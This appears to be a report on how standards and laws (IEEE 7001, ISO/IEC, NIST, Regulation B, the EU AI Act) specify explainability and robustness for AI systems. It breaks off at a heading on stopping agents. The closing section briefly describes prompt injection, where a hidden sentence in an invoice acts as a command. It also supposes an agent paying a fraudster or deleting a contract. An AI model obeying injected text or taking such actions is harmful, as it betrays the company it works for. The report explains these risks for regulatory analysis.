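Winfield and colleagues apply the draft to RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot that runs on a remote server. The bear recognises faces, talks to children and shuffles around the floor.

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual warns parents about risks such as addiction and excessive trust, and there is an interactive guide online. |
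| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | It has a certificate under a European standard for electric toys, and certifiers can read how the maker validated it. |
| Accident investigators | 2 | It logs sensor inputs, commands and movements. |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | They can read an ethical risk assessment of the bear. |

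The exercise is useful because the risk assessment had found that the original design kept no log, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate. But an assessor could award all these scores without learning anything about how the chatbot generates its answers. If the bear gives a child dangerous advice, the log may show what was said to it and when, but not why it gave that advice. The toy certificate helps little, since a safety standard for electric toys mainly covers hazards such as overheating.

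A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a completely opaque robot with a good manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues think it is misleading to claim compliance without giving details, and want makers to publish the score for each group. They expect makers to choose suitable levels through an ethical risk assessment. In a second invented example, the maker of a hospital vacuum cleaner decides not to log reasons because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. A hospital that disagreed could demand level 4 for investigators in its contract, and the robot could then fail to meet that requirement.

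IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each group, so the published standard probably fills the draft's gap at level 5 for users.

### What ISO/IEC and NIST ask for

A system can fail a stated level of IEEE 7001 much more easily than it can fail the later ISO/IEC documents or NIST's principles. TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification on explainability, describes methods of explanation and gives guidance on which methods suit which purposes. Its stated scope does not mention requirements.

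Its definitions allow an explanation to express either a "rationale" or a "justification". A rationale identifies what affected the decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a network rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, and the applicant also has large debts. "Your debts are too high" could be a justification, even though the debts didn't affect the result. A regulator who wants the real reason therefore has to ask for a rationale.

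ISO/IEC TS 6254 also allows that an explanation for an ordinary user may put ease of understanding ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings, on the grounds that a developer needs to know which part of the system to change, while a customer needs to know what they can change about their own situation. This is sensible advice on presentation, but it would be a poor basis for an accident investigation.

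ISO/IEC 12792, a full International Standard on transparency, classifies the information that a maker might disclose about a system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets (ISO/IEC, 2025). This gives buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary. A company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model can refer to the supplier's description of the model and add its own account of the product's intended uses.

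However, the items are only useful to consider "in at least some cases". ISO/IEC let an organisation weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure, and mention proprietary code, privacy and contracts as grounds for leaving things out. An assessor would struggle to fail a maker who disclosed very little but gave a reason for each omission. The standard is more useful as a source for other committees, which could make selected items mandatory. In Europe, the transparency standard meant to support the AI Act was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).

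NIST's principles come closest to a definition of a good explanation. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a system should

- supply evidence or reasons for its results,
- make them understandable to the people who receive them,
- describe correctly how it reached the result, and
- operate only in conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough.

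The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a system could satisfy it with an explanation that is wrong and unreadable. The second and third require explanations to be understandable and accurate, but Phillips and colleagues write that researchers are still developing ways to measure both, so the principles have no thresholds. They add that the accuracy of an explanation is independent of the accuracy of the decision, so a system may accurately explain a bad decision. Under the fourth principle, a bird classifier should decline to name a picture of an apple. This is in effect a requirement for a monitor, and it has the same difficulties as the detectors described earlier.

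Phillips and colleagues compare AI systems with people, who can be worse at explaining their own choices than one might expect. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet they said they chose it for its quality, and almost nobody mentioned its position.

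### Testing whether an explanation is true

The fidelity of an explanation is how closely it matches what the model does. Suppose a bank approximates its neural network with a short list of rules and uses the rules to explain decisions. An assessor can run both on 10,000 past applications and count how often they agree, a measure TS 6254 calls behavioural accuracy. If the network approves 95 per cent of applications, a single rule that approves every application will agree with it 95 per cent of the time but explain no refusals. The assessor should therefore measure agreement on refusals separately. Even full agreement shows only that the rules and the network give the same answers, since the rules may use income where the network uses postcode.

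For pictures, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heat map of the most important pixels. The assessor can grey out the highest-ranked pixels and check whether the network's score falls faster than when random pixels are greyed out. But the score may fall just because a picture full of grey spots is unlike anything in the training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by retraining networks on the altered pictures. A network retrained with 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random still classified about 64 per cent of photographs correctly, compared with about 77 per cent for intact ones. Several popular methods of making these maps were no better than random choice at finding the pixels that the network needed.

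Stability is the second property to test. If a bank refuses two applicants whose incomes differ by one dollar, and tells one that income was the main reason and the other that debt was, at least one of them has grounds to complain. An assessor can make small changes to an input that don't change the answer, and measure how much the explanation changes. As with local robustness, a useless method can score perfectly, here by always giving the same explanation.

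### Heat maps from networks that had learned nothing

An explanation of a network's decisions should change if the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for several common methods that produce heat maps, using a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised the weights one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compared each new heat map with the original. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

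The simplest map, the gradient, shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. It passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps did not change however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Someone using them to debug a network would see much the same picture whether or not the network had learned anything. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model or training data.

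Two other methods, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results, and a small example shows why. Suppose a picture has four pixels, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a network multiplies them by the weights 3, −2, 1 and −1 and adds the results. The gradient is the list of weights, and multiplying it by the input gives the map 0, 0, 1, −1. If the weights change to −1, 4, −2 and 2, the map becomes 0, 0, −2, 2. Both nonzero values have changed sign, but a viewer who ignores signs sees the same two pixels highlighted, because the black background stays zero whatever the weights are. In the photograph classifier, the correlation with the original map, counting signs, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the outline of a bird remained visible after several more steps.

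In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. The networks memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training pictures, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of each digit as relevant. A doctor who saw such a map over a scan could easily take it as evidence that the network had found the tumour.

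Part of the result may be due to the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. When a picture contains one object on an empty background, a heat map has little else to highlight. Its experiments therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object and passed the test. A committee that adopts the test should therefore also specify the pictures, for example (with invented figures): "On 500 pictures that each contain at least two objects, the mean rank correlation between heat maps before and after randomisation shall be below 0.2." A method that fails this test is unsuitable for debugging, but one that passes may still be wrong, because nobody knows what the correct map for a real network looks like.

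Researchers still use the test on newer models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier whose answer is by design a sum of contributions from separate patches of the picture. The maps changed greatly when the weights did, and the paper presents this as a sign that the maps show what the model uses. Also in 2025, Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues tried the idea on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can label. They found that features were about as interpretable in models with random weights as in trained models, so a readable label for a feature is weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. The reasons that language models write out for their answers need the same kind of checking.

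### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

An explanation can be true and stable but useless to the person who gets it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a model. The model used either two facts about each flat or eight, and participants saw either the formula or only the model's prediction. The versions gave practically the same predictions, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from the presentation.

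Participants who saw the formula with two facts were best at predicting the model's output. TS 6254 calls this property simulatability. However, they did not follow the model's good predictions more closely, and showing people the formula made them worse at correcting the model's large errors. One test case was a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it gave each bathroom a high value. People who saw only the prediction were more likely to notice that something was odd. The likely cause is information overload, since the difference disappeared in a later experiment that drew attention to the unusual feature.

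These participants were not estate agents and had little to lose, so the result may not apply to an engineer who studies a model for weeks. It is still a serious problem for any requirement that assumes people who can read a model will catch its errors. In the New York experiment, a warning that read "unusual number of bathrooms" would have helped participants more than the formula. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people performed with an AI system. Winfield and colleagues had a related worry about IEEE 7001, because in one study explanations made people overconfident in a model. A committee that wants explanations to prevent mistakes should test whether they do, by giving users cases that include known errors and counting how many they catch with and without the explanation.

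### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019, arguing that developers should stop trying to explain black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read instead. An explanation produced afterwards is a second, simpler model of the first. If it matched the first model completely, nobody would need the first one. TR 5469 similarly suggests that engineers could rewrite a fully explained network as ordinary software. If the explanation matches in 90 per cent of cases, one person in ten may get a false account of a decision about their loan or their freedom.

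This would be acceptable if black boxes were much more accurate, but Rudin maintains that they often are not when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age, income or past convictions. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will offend again. It uses up to 137 items of information, and its formula is secret. On data from Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. With these rules, a defendant can check the facts used and a lawyer can object that the first rule uses sex and age, which they cannot do when the formula is secret.

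Readable models can also expose faults that accuracy tests miss. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on hospital records that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Learning the pattern would have improved the model's score on held-out records, since they contain it too. Doctors could see the pattern in a readable model and remove it.

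The argument is much weaker for images. No one can write useful rules about individual pixels, and readable image models usually have to be partly neural networks. One design, by Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues, classifies a bird by identifying parts of its picture, such as a red head, that resemble parts of training pictures. It was almost as accurate as ordinary networks. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that noise or image compression could make the network's judgments of resemblance differ from what people plainly see. HiT gives up some accuracy to show how much each patch of an image contributes, and a user still has to guess which features of the patch mattered. For text, a list of weighted words may be enough to sort complaints by department, but no readable model comes near a large language model at answering questions or writing code.

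The philosopher Alex John London gave a different reply in 2019, arguing that careful trials of a black box matter more than an account of its workings. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. The comparison is fair when conditions stay the same. However, networks that detect pneumonia in X-rays have done worse at new hospitals, partly because they had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. A trial at the original hospital cannot reveal this problem, so an account of what the network relies on can help people find it before it harms anyone.

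Rudin proposes a rule that would forbid black-box models in certain high-stakes decisions, but only if an interpretable model performs as well. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require anyone who sells a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. An assessor could check that report by rerunning the comparison, but the seller has little incentive to put much work into the interpretable model. A committee could reduce this problem by letting outsiders submit their own models.

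### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. It must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must relate to factors the credit scoring system actually scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. An applicant can sue over a notice that breaks these rules, and a court can award an individual up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

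Lenders can comply with this most easily when the score is a sum of points. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the main reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants. The table shows both comparisons for an invented applicant who scored 155 when the pass mark was 200.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
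|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Debt relative to income | 35 | 60 | 62 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 38 | 45 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant loses the most points on debt (25), then on late payments (20). Compared with all applicants, the largest loss is on length of credit history (35), and debt comes third (27). Both answers are legal and faithful to the scorecard. Even when a model is completely readable, its decision may have no single main reason, so a rule that requires one must either specify the comparison group or leave the choice to the lender.

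In a neural network, the factors also interact. Suppose a network takes off 40 points only when an applicant has both a low income and a high debt. Debt accounts for all 40 points if we compare the applicant with someone who has the same income and little debt, but income accounts for all 40 if we compare them with someone who has the same debt and a high income. Shapley values, a common method from game theory, average each factor's effect over the orders in which the factors could change, and would assign 20 points to each. That is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show that the applicant could have avoided the entire penalty by changing either factor.

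In a 2022 circular on such models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Lenders may use explanation methods that approximate the model, but they must be able to validate the approximation, and the CFPB warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on a standard form. If a lender cut someone's credit because of the kinds of shops they used, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

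The CFPB can easily withdraw circulars, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents of various kinds. In November 2025 it also proposed narrowing Regulation B's discrimination provisions, but it did not propose changing the section on reasons. The duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself, so only Congress can remove it. A lender may face less pressure from the CFPB in 2026 than in 2022, but an applicant who gets a false reason can still sue.

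The Act does not forbid neural networks, but a lender that uses one has to show that the reasons it gives each refused applicant lowered that applicant's score, and has to be ready to defend its method to a judge. With a points system, the lender can show this by subtracting one number from another. Many lenders will find that a slightly more accurate network is not worth the extra work. Those that disagree have a strong incentive to build networks whose factors do not interact, or interact only in ways they can describe in a letter.

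## The EU AI Act and the European standards written to support it

European lenders face a different law, the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The company that supplies a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, has to show that the system meets a set of requirements before selling it or putting it into use. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer.

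An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including hiring, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

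Articles 13 to 15 cover explanation, safe failure and robustness. They are binding, and a provider that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They are also much vaguer than ISO and IEC would allow in a standard.

### What Articles 13 to 15 require

Article 13 requires providers to make a system's operation transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances known to reduce that accuracy. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". The provider of a credit-scoring system must therefore tell a bank what a score of 640 means and for which applicants the score is less accurate, but might not have to show why one applicant scored 640.

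Article 86 separately gives applicants and others affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not specify how closely the explanation must match the network's calculation.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, and disregard or reverse them. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". This is the Act's closest equivalent to a traditional fail-safe requirement, but it relies on a person noticing the problem. Stopping a credit system leaves applications waiting for a clerk, but stopping a system that controls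 pressure in a gas network may be dangerous, so the provider has to work out what a safe state would be. Article 14 sets no time limit for reaching that state.

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers must declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions. Backup and fail-safe plans are measures that providers "may" use, so a provider can comply without a fallback if the system is robust enough in some other way.

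Article 15 has a stricter rule for systems that keep learning while in use. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a credit network that retrains on its own decisions gets no data on whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a mistaken refusal can make the next one more likely.

### What the articles leave out

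The table compares the three articles with the five parts of a testable requirement.

| Part | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The system and its instructions | The system | The system |
| Conditions | Use by the deployer | The period of use | Errors, faults and inconsistencies, with no list or size |
| Measure | None | None | The provider chooses |
| Threshold | "Sufficiently" transparent | "Effectively" overseen | "Appropriate", "as resilient as possible" |
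| Test method | None | None | None |

The Act also does not ban opaque models. Rudin would forbid them in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well, but the Act has no such rule, even for law enforcement. Article 13 concerns the output, which a deployer may be able to interpret without understanding the model.

Some vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers both toys and asylum decisions. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which would be unnecessary if adequate ones existed. Tamponi and colleagues point out that lawmakers left the practical detail to harmonised standards.

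### How a harmonised standard would fill the gap

Since 1985, EU legislators have set essential requirements for products, and standards bodies have supplied the technical detail. The European Commission described the steps in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, which write the standard. If the Commission finds the standard satisfactory, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and anyone who follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so a provider that follows a robustness standard still has to show separately that its system is secure against attackers.

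Providers that do not follow harmonised standards can lose the right to assess themselves. For most Annex III uses, the provider does its own conformity assessment whether or not it follows them. For biometric systems, it can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules written by the Commission. Some product laws also let makers avoid an outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Under a 2026 amendment to the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a maker of high-risk AI can now use that option only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements. But according to the same paragraph of the amendment, classification as high-risk does not affect the maker's choice of procedure, so the Commission or a court may have to reconcile the two sentences.

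The EU's law on standardisation, Regulation (EU) 1025/2012, requires the Commission to check the standards. In the 2016 James Elliott case, the EU's Court of Justice stressed the importance of this control when it ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law. The Commission's checklist requires tests that others can reproduce and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that let makers choose a robustness threshold after seeing how their network performs, as the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 does, would have trouble meeting the second criterion. The checklist also calls for requirements on the product and its properties, not on a company's competence or resources. Taken literally, this excludes many process requirements, although Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system, which consists largely of such requirements.

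Adopting an existing international standard does not always work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, as a way to meet Article 17 because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. It also reports that JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness with ISO/IEC, citing the specific European context.

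### What the Commission asked for

The Commission made its first request, M/593, in May 2023, before the Act was final. It covers ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment, and lists accuracy and robustness separately. A second request, M/613, updated it in 2025 to match the final Act. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months, including how they have involved small companies and civil society.

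M/593 is much more specific than Article 15. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, including design and development requirements and testing procedures. The standards should address risks common to AI systems and, where relevant, particular domains and uses. Where they cannot cover every purpose, they should at least describe a range of technical options and explain how to apply them.

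CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of 30 April 2025. That October, their technical boards adopted what CEN and CENELEC (2025) called an exceptional package of measures to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. One measure was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

### A robustness standard that started again

There have been three plans for the robustness standard. The first made robustness one subject in a single document. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, dates that document from March 2024. JTC 21 circulated a working draft to national experts in November 2024, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). By May 2025 the committee had divided the document in two. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2, numbered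 prEN 18229-2, covered accuracy and robustness.

The joint draft on accuracy and robustness came fairly close to publication for comment. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that JTC 21 circulated a revised version in December 2025 and dealt with the last objections on 28 and 30 January 2026. The working group then planned to send its final text to the Commission before the public enquiry, when anyone can comment and national bodies vote.

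By July 2026, however, the number 18229-2 was used for transparency, and Portail Qualité's list of the main drafts did not include accuracy or robustness. Two new projects, part 4 on accuracy and part 5 on robustness, began on 4 August.

| Part | Subject | Item in M/593 | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | 3 | Under development in July 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | 4 | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
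| 3 | Human oversight | 5 | Under development in July 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | 6 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | 7 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The catalogue entries don't explain the change, but it may have been made to match the Commission's request. The five parts now correspond to items 3 to 7 of that request, which StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists in the same order. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, its main complaints included their structure and scope, how they fitted together, and how detailed their technical requirements were. With one part for each item, the Commission can assess and cite each separately, and a dispute over robustness no longer delays the part on transparency. The accuracy and robustness text may also have not been good enough, since those were the two subjects that had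 to start again as new projects.

DIN still lists part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary below that title describes requirements for transparency, so anyone looking for the robustness draft could easily buy the wrong document.

The other standards give a rough idea of when part 5 might be ready. JTC 21 finished its working text on transparency in January 2026, and the German edition of the enquiry draft is dated a year later. The quality management standard was published about six months after its enquiry ended. If part 5 takes as long, and its enquiry lasts three months, it would be published in about May 2028. The committee could be faster if it reuses the joint draft, but the Commission would still have to assess the result.

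### What is known of the drafts

JTC 21 keeps its drafts confidential until the enquiry, so public descriptions are a better guide to the drafts' subjects than to their wording. Each part of 18229 is to contain "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance". No public description gives a threshold for robustness or a test that a system must pass.

The drafts on related subjects are a little clearer. ETUC describes a risk management standard, prEN 18228, with methods for deciding whether a provider's measures reduce risk to an acceptable level. It covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, with explicit attention to vulnerable people. A standard on datasets, prEN 18284, defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. These measurements could show that a credit network's training data include very few self-employed applicants, whom the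 network is then likely to misjudge.

Two further documents, both on measurement, are the most useful for an assessor testing a product. prEN 18281 covers ways to evaluate the accuracy of systems that analyse images. ISO/IEC 23282 does the same for systems that process language, and includes requirements for how evaluators apply each measure. Two assessors using the same methods should get similar figures for the same system, but they would still need a standard or a contract that sets an acceptable figure.

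EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the main standards to be published. Its public enquiry ended in January 2026 without enough support and with 1,288 comments, but Portail Qualité listed it as published by July. It sets requirements for how a provider organises its work. The committee has thus been quicker to agree on process requirements than on how well a system must perform.

### One standard or many?

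Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a single general standard can define robustness usefully. They argue that the relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the type of model, and compare two neural networks for medical images. One detects kidney cancer in tissue samples. Its developers were concerned about deliberate manipulation, so they tested it with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones as well.

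Both teams compared the network's AUROC before and after the disturbance, so their reports would look similar. Yet the first test does not measure how the cancer detector performs in another country, and the second does not measure whether an attacker could fool the tuberculosis detector. If a standard let providers choose any recognised robustness test, each could pick one its network was likely to pass.

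Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose guidance in several layers. A general standard would define terms and principles, and standards for particular domains would list the relevant disturbances and match them with tests. The standards bodies would also keep a public repository of methods and benchmarks, and providers could add their own experience to it. The repository would help because standards are slow to change and a benchmark can become outdated within months. But it would be informative only, so using a method from it would not give a provider the presumption of conformity.

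The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, prefers a small number of general standards, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. General standards take less work to write and maintain. They also cover uses that no specialist committee has thought of, and a company that sells the same model to schools, employers and banks needs to follow only one. A separate robustness standard for each of the eight areas in Annex III and the eleven product laws to which the AI requirements still apply directly would add 19 documents to the work of a committee that already had 35 under development in July 2026.

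However, the Joint Research Centre also wants the general standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to apply to a specific use. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible, but it is partly possible, because a general standard can require particular evidence without setting a pass mark. For example, it could say: "The provider shall test the system on data from at least three sites that supplied no training data, and shall state the result for each site." This requirement works for systems that process X-rays, job applications or factory camera images, and an assessor can check whether it has been met. Such testing would also have revealed the problem with pneumonia detectors that had learned to recognise the hospital.

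People who know the domain have to set the pass mark. A committee on chest X-rays could require a network to detect at least 90 per cent of tuberculosis cases at every test hospital. To estimate a detection rate of about 90 per cent to within three percentage points, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, an assessor needs about 380 patients with tuberculosis from each hospital. A specialist committee can judge whether hospitals can supply that many, but a committee responsible for every use of AI probably lacks the knowledge to do so.

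JTC 21 seems to be moving towards the general approach. The early plans for the framework included "a method to contextualize" its requirements for particular domains and applications. The newer summaries of the parts on transparency and accuracy, in entries from DIN and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, omit this method and describe the documents as not specific to any sector. The documents themselves may still contain the method. The 2026 amendment could also bring back some of the sector detail, because it obliges the Commission to request standards that help providers comply with the AI Act and the product laws together.

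### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, list late standards among the reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

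The Commission originally proposed starting the duties once standards and other support were ready, and no later than these dates. The final text has only the fixed dates. If part 5 appears in May 2028, providers of hiring and credit systems will have had to meet Article 15 for five months without a harmonised standard on robustness. The Commission could adopt common specifications to cover that period. In February 2026 it was not planning any, but it said it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

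The delay also means that more systems may never have to comply. Systems already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could install an opaque hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without complying. The amendment does not state whether retraining counts as a significant change. Exempting all retraining would leave a large gap, because a retrained network can treat applicants quite differently even if its layers, inputs and purpose stay the same.

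The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In the factory cell with a laser scanner, the network that plans the robot arm's movements is used for performance, so whether it counts depends on whether a bad plan could hurt someone despite the scanner. A similar question separates levels C and D in TR 5469.

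### Machines that go on learning

The robot arm comes mainly under the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027. It is stricter than the AI Act on one point. Makers of most machinery can assess their own products, but safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" need an outside assessment, even if the maker follows harmonised standards. The same applies to such systems built into a machine.

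The Machinery Regulation also sets design requirements for control systems of this kind. They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The machine must allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the maker must keep that data for a year. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The first requirement is similar to having a supervisor keep the system within a safe envelope, and an assessor can test it by trying to make the arm leave its zone. The maker can meet all these requirements without explaining how the network works.

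The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that continue to learn after delivery, which TR 5469 already excludes from safety functions, so the rule would apply to very few products. On a broad reading, it also covers a network that stopped learning before delivery, such as the one that detects people near the arm. The broad reading would protect workers better, because a fixed network can also miss someone crouching, but the word "evolving" fits the narrow reading better.

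Machinery would also have had to meet Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act directly. The 2026 amendment removed this requirement by moving machinery to Section B of Annex I, which lists products, such as cars and aircraft, that follow their own sector's rules. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, makers who follow the harmonised standards written for the AI Act are presumed to meet the new requirements. Part 5 of 18229 could therefore still determine how a maker tests the robot arm's network. The amendment keeps the outside assessment of self-evolving components.

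### Who writes the requirements

The public usually cannot identify the people who write the standards that decide how a law applies. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, meeting minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients.

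The European Commission replied that it does not know the experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part. The Commission accepts, following a 2024 Court of Justice ruling, that the public has a right to see harmonised standards, but argues that this right begins only once it has cited them. It also considers industry's central role reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

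The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Of 195 eligible participants, 146 responded. If everyone who did not reply worked in industry, the true share could be as low as 38 per cent. "Independents" may also include consultants with industry clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted that information published.

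The European Ombudsman's case record (2026) shows a decision on 25 November with no finding of maladministration. Two days later, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho nevertheless asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more openly. The robustness standard is a good reason for more openness. JTC 21 has moved it from one document to another and restarted it without a public explanation. Unless the practice changes, people outside the committee will not see whether part 5 contains any thresholds until the public enquiry begins.

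## General-purpose models and AI agents

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on a system's purpose, such as scoring loan applicants. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no single purpose. Its developer sells the same model to people who want to translate a poem, summarise a contract or write a program. An AI agent is a general-purpose model that can use tools. The model writes a command, for example to open a file or send an email. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. This can go on for hours without anyone reading the commands.

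### Why the older requirements fit badly

Engineers set a SIL for a specific hazardous event, such as a burst gas tank. A company might tell an agent to "sort out the unpaid invoices", and the agent could pay a fraudster, delete the only copy of a contract or insult a customer. The model's developer cannot know which of these is possible, because the company decides which tools to connect. Nobody can set one tolerable failure rate for hazards that differ from company to company.

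An agent's operational design domain is just as hard to define. An agent that reads email has to deal with whatever people send, some of which may be hostile. The model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, so a sentence hidden in an invoice can act as a command. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection.

An agent also often has no obvious safe state. Switching it off prevents further action, but may leave the company worse off than if the agent had finished or never started.

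### Stopping an agent halfway through a payment run

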